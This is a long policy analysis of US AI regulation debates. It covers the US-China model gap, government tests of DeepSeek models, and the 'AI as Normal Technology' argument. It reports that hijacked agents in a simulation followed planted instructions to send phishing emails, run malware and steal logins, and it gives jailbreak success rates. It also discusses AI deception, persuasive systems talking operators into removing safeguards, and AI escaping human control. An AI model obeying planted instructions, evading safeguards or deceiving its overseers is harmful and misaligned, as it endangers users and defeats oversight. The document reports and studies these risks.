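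In one of Gan's scenarios, this approach reduced the chance that people permanently lose control of AI from 75% to 8%. Customers received no AI services for the first two years, but lost only 13% of the services' value over five years. With more productive safety research, the version with the smallest loss began with seven and a half months of safety work, and customers lost about 4%. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from a measurement. Nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. If the research were less than about 57% as productive as Gan assumed, no policy in his model could keep the monthly risk under its limit without a delay of more than a year.

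## Comparisons with China's AI capabilities

The further ahead American developers are, the longer they could pause for safety before a Chinese rival overtook them. In 2025, some American officials put Chinese models a few months behind, while others described a lead that China could hardly close. Officials used both assessments to argue against regulation.

### What officials said about the gap

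Trump's AI adviser David Sacks gave the most specific estimates. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reportedly cost a fraction of what American competitors spent. Sacks said R1 was about as capable as OpenAI's o1, released about four months earlier, and he put the American lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He thought American companies had grown complacent and blamed diversity programmes, not safety testing, for distracting them.

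On 10 June he repeated the estimate, called it "a very close race" and warned that excessive regulation could damage American innovation, as Alper reported in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (2025). The White House later explained that he was referring to AI models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to techpartner.news' *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*. The law firm Mintz (2025) took his remarks as a sign that the administration would support a provision in a House bill to override state AI laws.

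Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, was more confident. On 16 September he spoke of "an insurmountable lead" for the United States if it built with enough determination, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). He also said the race with China was one reason "we don't want California to set the rules for AI", but he accepted a role for government in testing standards and in keeping sensitive equipment from adversaries. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, he said "the metric is market share" and defined winning as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications.

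At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2026, Trump said that the United States was leading China "by a lot", a claim that *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated half true. Sacks said there the same day that "we could lose the AI race" if the states passed 1,200 different AI laws (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). He also cited Stanford University research in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI more beneficial than harmful. Those figures measure public opinion and don't show which public is right about the danger.

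If a small lead and a large lead both count against regulation, the size of the lead matters little to the argument. The two positions are consistent if light regulation created the lead and heavier regulation would end it. But then officials needed to show that regulation mattered more than the country's other advantages. The experts Tuquero interviewed emphasised chips and also mentioned research talent and alliances with countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands.

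### Benchmarks, release lag, computing power and adoption

Officials could describe China as close or distant partly because there are several ways to measure the gap. One is to compare scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Developers may have trained a model on public tasks, which raises its score without making it more useful. *How far behind are open models?* compares downloadable (open-weight) models with the best closed models on 17 benchmarks. The downloadable models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Many leading downloadable models are Chinese, though the paper does not compare countries. The gap was smallest around January 2025, so Sacks made his first estimate at a particularly good time for China.

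Release lag measures how long a Chinese model takes to match an American model's benchmark scores. The research group Epoch AI put the average at seven months since 2023, according to Tuquero. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, gave a range of 6 to 18 months. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in September 2025 that China was "nanoseconds" behind, but he had a commercial interest in persuading Washington that chip restrictions weren't working. Release lag has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks it relies on, and it leaves out models that companies have built but not released.

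The gap in computing power was much wider. Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted in spring 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would still have better chips and far more of them. Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so China's usable computing power may be lower than the chips' specifications suggest, but DeepSeek found ways to do more with fewer chips.

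Adoption is the measure closest to Krishnan's definition of winning, but it is also the hardest to determine. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That growth may have started from a low base, and a person who downloads a model may never use it. Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, but Axios pointed out that this would be difficult for Chinese systems. Experts told Tuquero that the available figures on which models companies prefer are generally unreliable.

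### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

The US Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

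The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One of the American models also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's for similar performance across 13 benchmarks, although DeepSeek had a reputation for being cheap.

CAISI found much larger differences in security. It first tested agents, models that carry out tasks such as reading email and running programs. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting malicious instructions in the material it reads. Agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

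CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. With one common technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. In a separate test, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His safety warning applies only to people deciding whether to use a Chinese product, since avoiding DeepSeek's models does not protect anyone from criminals who use them. Lutnick also did not mention that the American models still answered 8% of malicious requests under a common attack. NIST did not say in its announcement whether any of the seven models could help someone make a biological or chemical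 weapon, although in June Lutnick's department had named both dangers as priorities for CAISI.

Lutnick wanted to promote American AI, so readers might suspect that CAISI had chosen tests that American models would pass. Its next major report on DeepSeek, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), gives some reassurance. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of the seven, a less favorable result for American companies than its 2025 cost finding.

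The V4 report also shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was about eight months behind. The table compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 90% | 96% |
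| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench, a private CAISI test | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, a CAISI test | Hacking challenges | 32%, estimated from a sample | 71% |

The two models look similar in the first three rows partly because both score close to full marks. CAISI combined the results using a statistical method from school testing, in which a model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty. Every additional 200 points on the resulting scale triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

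### From "China is close" to "do not slow down"

Sacks's argument against regulation relied on a short lead, but he left several steps unstated. In full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Chinese developers are only months behind American ones.
2. Safety rules would delay American developers long enough to use up the lead.
3. Chinese developers would carry on at the same speed in the meantime.
4. A Chinese lead would do more harm than the rules would prevent.
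5. Therefore the United States should not adopt the rules.

The first step was broadly right for models in 2025, whichever estimate one prefers.

Whether regulation would erase the American lead over China depends on the rule. Sacks gave his best example after he left office, when he told an interviewer that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and could lose the race if it created "an FDA for AI", according to Market Briefs. Testing a new drug for the FDA, the American medicines regulator, takes years, and a process that long would use up a lead of months.

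A short test before release would reduce the American lead over China but not eliminate it. If every American model had to spend six weeks in testing, a six-month lead would shrink to about four and a half months and stay there, as long as developers kept working on the next model during the test. A duty to report test results would cause even less delay. Sacks's complaint about 1,200 state laws is also partly about their inconsistency, which a single federal safety law could solve.

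Sacks himself gave a reason to doubt the third step. He said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, training its own model to imitate their answers. He expected American companies to slow down the "copycat models" by taking measures against distillation. If Chinese developers learn from American models after release, delaying an American release delays them too, though not by the same amount, because DeepSeek also devised efficient methods of its own, which Sacks expected American companies to adopt.

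The fourth step is the most important and had the least support. China could gain military and political power from better AI, and an American government has good reason to want to prevent that. Officials needed estimates of both this harm and the risk from American models to weigh one against the other, but they gave neither. They also needed a reason to think that a Chinese leader in AI would be more reckless than an American one.

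Krishnan's definition of the race as a competition for market share weakens the argument further. Under that definition, a lead of a few weeks at the frontier matters less than whether customers choose American products. CAISI had just shown that American models were much harder to hijack, so good safety testing could help American companies sell them.

A short lead can be a reason to test sooner. If American models show what capabilities adversaries will soon have, as the White House argued in the US Action Plan, a lead of three to six months gives the government about that long to prepare, and less if it tests late. Sacks similarly warned in 2026 that Chinese models could have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*.

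### The case for chip controls and stronger security

Others used the same comparisons to argue for restricting exports. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued that Huawei, China's main AI chip developer, could not catch up with Nvidia soon. It said that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. It concluded that the United States should keep its chip export controls because they protected the country's largest advantage.

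The Trump administration loosened export controls on AI chips in January 2026, when it let Nvidia sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to China. Nvidia had to pay a 25% tariff and could ship China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

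Krishnan had defended earlier sales of weaker chips by arguing that they took revenue from Huawei and so slowed its development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought such sales were self-defeating because the chips would help China improve its models. Krishnan's argument could be right over a decade, if Chinese companies came to depend on American hardware. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that every month counts, since the chips help Chinese developers now. In his June 2025 speech, Sacks measured the race in months when he discussed models, but on chip exports he worried about whether Huawei's chips would be everywhere in five years.

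A close race also strengthens the case for security at American laboratories. A spy who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can give a rival months of progress in a day. Distillation is slower but requires only access to the model's answers. OpenAI told Fox News that it takes countermeasures, including "a careful process for which frontier capabilities to include in released models", and wanted to work with the government to protect the most capable ones. Sacks favoured such measures, and so accepted that an American company can sometimes protect its lead by limiting access to its models, although he thought safety rules that limited access would endanger that lead.

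### The gap in late 2026

At the end of 2026, China's models were still close to the leading ones, but the country remained far behind in computing power. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long the best downloadable models took to match the scores of proprietary models. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On 3 December it was still the best downloadable model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

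The lag drops whenever a Chinese company releases a better model, then grows daily until the next such release. Sacks measured it at its lowest point when he compared R1 with o1. Raschka put R1 130 days behind at release, close to Sacks's four months. Neither calculation includes unreleased models, so the laboratories may be further apart or closer together.

Raschka also found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the proprietary frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi. This gap matters for safety as well as market share, because the most capable open-weight model is Chinese and an American rule about releasing models does not apply to it.

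*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They put the centre's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is only about 12% of Colossus 2.

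Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed this one. DeepSeek has reportedly planned a larger one, with at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). But Epoch AI researchers Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei's chips to provide roughly one twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and thought export controls would keep Huawei behind until at least 2030.

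### Whether China would ignore the danger

The argument against slowing down is strongest if Chinese developers would race ahead whatever the risk. That assumption was already doubtful in 2025, because China had signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a much stronger warning. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"; Qing Yuan 青原, 2026) said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It warned that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival, and it called for keeping AI under human control at all times. The journal repeated the warning on its website eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026).

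According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The post cautioned that the essay may be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it did not call for slowing down. Qing Yuan also criticised export controls and the use of national security to justify them. Because trust between the powers was low, the essay proposed starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, which would postpone cooperation on the gravest danger it had described.

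Chinese leaders also appear to worry more about other risks than about human extinction. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, described social disruption as the more immediate Chinese fear. It said that two months before the essay, Beijing had dismissed American warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering". Chinese developers are also pressing ahead. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

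American officials can therefore no longer assume that China's leaders are unaware of the danger, but they cannot count on Chinese restraint either. Negotiating is the obvious way to find out whether China would agree to limits. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and said the next day that they had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting added little detail about what either side had promised.

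## The argument that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a technology changes society only as people learn to use it, which takes decades. They therefore give much less weight to a lead of a few months than the American officials who described a race with China and often treated such a lead as decisive. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that this takes neither drastic laws nor scientific breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

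If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments have time to deal with most dangers as they appear. Theirs is the best-developed argument a government could cite for giving catastrophic risk less priority, although they asked for more safety regulation than the White House did.

### Four stages with separate speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. A breakthrough in the first does not by itself speed up the others.

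| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | The cost of computing power; researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Real-world testing where errors are costly; knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | People and companies decide to use the products | The time it takes to learn new tools and change habits |
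| Diffusion | Use spreads through the economy | Reorganising companies; changing laws and social norms |

Self-driving cars illustrate the limit on innovation. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, which was possible because losing a game does no harm. Car developers used a similar loop, in which better software let cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades because developers could not freely test unproven cars on public roads.

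Hospitals had a similar experience with a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Electricity is the main example for diffusion. Almost 40 years passed between Thomas Edison's first central power station and a clear rise in productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

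Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same pattern in early figures for AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which meant faster adoption than the personal computer had. But most used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Measured by hours of use, AI may have spread more slowly than the computer.

### Why they expect people to keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable without limit. They argue that a capable system is dangerous only if it also gains power, meaning the ability to change the world around it, so they would concentrate on limiting that power. Researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep power from such a system, and concentrate instead on giving it the right aims.

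"AI as Normal Technology" argues that people can keep AI under control without approving every decision. An operator can audit a system before using it, monitor it for unusual behaviour, give it access only to the data and tools it needs, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. The paper predicts that companies will do much of this themselves, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. It also predicts that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The controls depend on this prediction, because a more persuasive system might talk its operators into removing a safeguard.

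They treat the main dangers separately:

- **Accidents.** Companies should bear most of the responsibility, and regulation should fill the gaps. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while Cruise lost its licence. But social media companies had less reason to be careful, because it was hard to trace harm to their products.
- **Misuse.** A model that writes a persuasive email cannot know whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. The main defences should therefore be outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and checks on people who buy dangerous biological materials.
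- **Misalignment.** An AI system might pursue aims that its developers and users did not intend. Narayanan and Kapoor called a catastrophe of this kind by far the most speculative of the risks, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question.

"AI as Normal Technology" used the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible to explain its doubts about catastrophic misalignment. If the robot broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. The obvious objection is that a cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power. The paper acknowledged that leading models had already shown some deception, but treated it as an engineering problem and pointed out that developers can examine the inside of a model. In 2025 developers could still learn little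 by doing so, as the White House acknowledged in the US Action Plan.

"AI as Normal Technology" leaves out military AI because much of it is secret and it has distinct dynamics. Governments therefore cannot rely on the paper for reassurance about military AI, which was among the uses the US Action Plan was meant to promote.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can calculate a meaningful probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model of how one would happen. So they would not weigh growth against extinction the way Charles Jones did. They want governments to choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right.

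"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. This includes early warning systems, better cyber defences, more technical expertise in government and research into how criminals use AI. The paper also favours open-weight models and competition between developers, though it acknowledges that these policies could make a superintelligent system harder to control. It opposes nonproliferation, its term for keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, because a society that relied on such barriers would have few other defences if they failed.

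The White House agreed with this programme in supporting open-weight models, DNA screening and AI for cyber defence. But Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers, a duty to report harmful incidents, and transparency requirements for companies developing high-stakes systems, whereas the US Action Plan relied on voluntary cooperation.

"AI as Normal Technology" rejected the idea that governments must choose between regulating AI and encouraging its adoption, calling "regulation versus diffusion" a "false tradeoff". For example, a 2000 American law encouraged online commerce by making electronic signatures valid, and drone use grew rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016. The paper objects to badly designed rules, such as those that treat all uses of AI in insurance as high-risk, including software that only reads scanned forms. A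 review on the legal site Jotwell noted that the paper's argument does not extend to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

### Who in government used the argument

No official speech, testimony or plan from 2025 is known to cite the essay. Two of the main documents, Clifford's plan and Vance's Paris speech, came out before the essay was published in April. The US Action Plan came out afterwards, but its footnotes do not cite the essay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vance did read the best-known rival work, *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI soon automates AI research.

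Narayanan and Kapoor thanked Dean Ball, the main drafter of the US Action Plan, for comments on a draft of their essay, so he knew their argument when he was writing the plan. He did not mention it when Statecraft interviewed him about the plan, so its influence on him is unknown.

The plan most closely resembles the essay in its passage on adoption. The White House wrote that the bottleneck was "limited and slow adoption", especially in large, established organisations, and not necessarily the supply of models or applications. It named healthcare as a slow sector and attributed the delay to distrust or poor understanding of AI, complex regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governing AI and reducing its risks. Of these causes, only complex regulation is an argument for fewer rules. Clearer standards and evidence of safety would help with the others. David Sacks's later remark that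 AI models do not set their own objectives also resembles the essay's view of control, but this does not show that he got the idea from the essay.

Clifford did cite an academic source for the importance of adoption, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Ding argues that the greatest gains from general-purpose technologies such as electricity go to the country that spreads them through the most industries, whereas many people assume that a country becomes powerful by dominating the newest industries and taking most of the profits. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers by using machine tools across its manufacturing. Japan later led in consumer electronics, while the United States spread computers more widely through its economy and stayed ahead. Ding attributes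 this success to a large supply of ordinary engineers more than to a few brilliant inventors.

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Clifford, cite Ding's book and thank him, so their essay and Clifford share a source. Ding's thesis supports Clifford's recommendations on skills and adoption, but it is a theory of economic power and does not address whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It also weakens the case for racing, because if power comes from decades of diffusion, a country could spend a few months testing a frontier model without losing its position.

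### Objections from the forecasters

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying software, but that the boldest users would set the pace of adoption. It said individual doctors had not waited for their hospitals, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also cited a study in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

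Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025, in a guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They said that counting the people who have access to a tool, or have tried it, does not show how much they use it or for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. The two sides measured different things, and neither set of figures shows how often AI changed a doctor's decision.

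The forecasters had a better argument about who needs to adopt AI. In their scenario, the important users are the AI laboratories, the government and the armed forces. The laboratories have expert staff, face little regulation and can use a new model as soon as they have built it. If AI speeds up AI research in the laboratories, slow adoption by hospitals and factories will not hold that research back.

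They also questioned whether learning has to be slow. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so the two decades that self-driving cars took may reflect how much data the software needed rather than a fixed limit. This constraint would weaken if future AI learned from less data. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that self-improvement would not remove obstacles outside the laboratory, such as regulation and the need for real-world experiments, but they admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself.

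The forecasters agreed that monitoring and restricted access would control systems about as capable as people. They expected the same measures to fail against much more capable systems, just as ordinary computer security fails against a determined foreign intelligence service. On speculative risk, they recalled early March 2020, when some people dismissed the danger of a COVID-19 pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. They were right that uncertainty about whether a risk exists is a reason to investigate it and take modest precautions, not to treat it as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this in practice, since they want more research and early warning, but calling the risk "speculative" makes it easier for a government to ignore.

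### What the two sides agreed

In November 2025 the two teams published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues). They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, which they defined as systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. If companies developed and deployed such systems within the next decade, the normal-technology view would have proved wrong. This is a clear test of the view, but a government that waited for the result would learn it too late to prepare.

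They also agreed that nobody has solved how to make AI behave as people intend, and that tests will often miss failures. They therefore thought people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe. Both teams wanted governments to require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures, and wanted independent auditors to examine models during and after training. They warned that rapid AI improvement in secret could be catastrophic.

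The statement came out four months after the US Action Plan, so the White House could not have used it. But it shows that the leading defenders of the normal-technology view supported mandatory transparency. Officials who accept their argument about adoption have no reason to think these defenders would support leaving disclosure up to developers.

### How the speed limits have held up

The limits on economic change looked strong in the first half of 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted that part of the argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). American unemployment was below 5%, GDP was growing at an average rate, and employment and pay were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. National totals can obscure large changes in a single profession, but these figures are evidence against the idea that AI had already transformed the whole economy.

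Adoption is slow partly because a system can be right most of the time and still fail unpredictably. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors proposed in February 2026 that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability had lagged behind.

In the joint statement, both teams expected that AI would not work on its own for long periods before strong AGI, but later evidence has weakened that expectation. Six months after the statement, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's report that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticised Google for withholding the code and for describing instructions of many thousands of lines as a single prompt. Yet they concluded that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods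 with little or no human help.

Agents that can work for long periods matter most for AI research, where much of the work is writing code and running experiments. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere near AI that could improve itself, a judgement that these agents make harder to defend. According to the joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic were already trying to automate their own research as fast as possible. Their success would test the essay's claim that obstacles outside the laboratory matter more than the speed of invention.

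Thompson disagreed mainly about safety. He thought AI's new and unforeseen abilities in cyberattack and biology justified extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor replied two weeks later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They explained that their argument about slow economic change had never applied to misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before causing harm. The danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders.

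They called a government measure extraordinary if it restricted activity before any harm had occurred, put the burden on people who did not cause the harm, or bypassed normal lawmaking. By this standard, they considered voluntary pre-release tests a mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They opposed wider restrictions because rivals could match a frontier model within months, and they warned that governments that neglected resilience would end up taking more drastic steps. The US government's order to Anthropic the following month met at least the first two criteria, and it came long before the blocked models could have spread through the economy.

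The slow adoption that "AI as Normal Technology" describes makes the problem of misuse worse. The paper lists schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended against AI-enabled cyberattack. Organisations like these take the longest to adopt new technology, including new defences, while an attacker can use a new model on the day of its release.

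## The claim that predictions of doom had failed

Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to change society slowly. In August 2025 Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, went further, claiming that predictions of catastrophe had already proved wrong. He was right that no developer had pulled far ahead of the others. But the main predictions of a rapid take-off in AI capabilities were for later dates, and a close race between developers is weak evidence about misuse or loss of control.

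### Sacks's post and Krishnan's verdict on AGI

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users found it a smaller improvement than they had expected. Two days later Sacks wrote on X, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the post and reproduced it in full in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*.

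According to Sacks, doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals "in the dust" and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He cited four observations against this prediction. The leading models had similar benchmark scores. Companies kept overtaking one another with each release, which he thought impossible in a rapid take-off. Models were specialising in areas such as coding, mathematics or personality, and none was becoming all-knowing. Models were also "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and people had to prompt them heavily and check their output.

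These are assertions on the four-grade scale. Sacks cited no benchmark scores, and he named no doomer, text or date, so readers could not tell whose predictions he meant. He cautioned that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended.

In the weeks after GPT-5's release, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful" and was "now effectively proven wrong". He did not say what he meant by "imminent". GPT-5's modest gains were some evidence against AGI within a year, but hardly any about the following five years, which matter more to a government writing laws or building a testing institute.

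Both men were defending a policy the administration had already chosen. The White House published the US Action Plan on 23 July, before either of them spoke, so GPT-5 cannot be the reason the plan contained so little about catastrophic risk.

AI companies had helped to create the expectations that GPT-5 failed to meet. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was calling the term unhelpful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). Altman's change of tone is a reason to discount what companies promise about their products, but it has less bearing on warnings from people who had no product to sell.

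### What people had predicted, and by when

Sacks's summary resembles an old argument. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Nick Bostrom developed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Two later warnings concerned particular models. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, and an open letter of March 2023 asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed forecast, appeared four months before Sacks's post.

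| Source | Prediction or warning | Due | Position in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A machine cleverer than any person designs better machines, which design better ones still | Probably before 2001 | The date was wrong |
| Bostrom | Once AI reaches human level, it may far surpass people within days, months or a few years | No date | Not yet due, since AI had not reached human level |
| OpenAI on GPT-2 | People could use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam | No date | OpenAI had released the full model after nine months and reported no strong evidence of misuse |
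| Open letter | More powerful systems could lead to a loss of control | No date | Developers had trained stronger models without a catastrophe |
| *AI 2027* | AI takes over coding, then becomes superintelligent | During 2027 | Not yet due |

Good's predicted date was clearly wrong, which is a reason to distrust confident dates. The GPT-2 warning comes closest to a false alarm, although OpenAI was worried about spam and fake news rather than a catastrophe. The open letter warned of a risk but did not say that disaster was likely within two years, so two years without one do not refute it, just as two years without a flood do not show that a town can do without its flood defences.

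Apart from Good, who had expected an intelligence explosion to happen decades earlier, none of these sources predicted that one model would have left the others behind by the summer of 2025. Kokotajlo and his co-authors assumed a close race at that stage, with rivals three to nine months behind the leading company, so their forecast implied that the leading models would be similar in capability.

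The clustering should have only slightly lowered estimates of the chance of a rapid take-off. For example, someone in early 2025 might have seen a 30% chance of one by 2030. They might also have thought models were 80% likely to still be close together in August 2025 if a take-off was coming, and 95% likely if it wasn't. Seeing the clustering should then have lowered their estimate from 30% to about 27%. These inputs are invented, but the result is similar for any take-off that is still years away. Sacks's observations showed that a take-off had not begun, but few people had claimed that it had.

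*AI 2027* can be checked more closely because it made numerical predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measured quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. *AI 2027* also correctly predicted that the AI agents of 2025 would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

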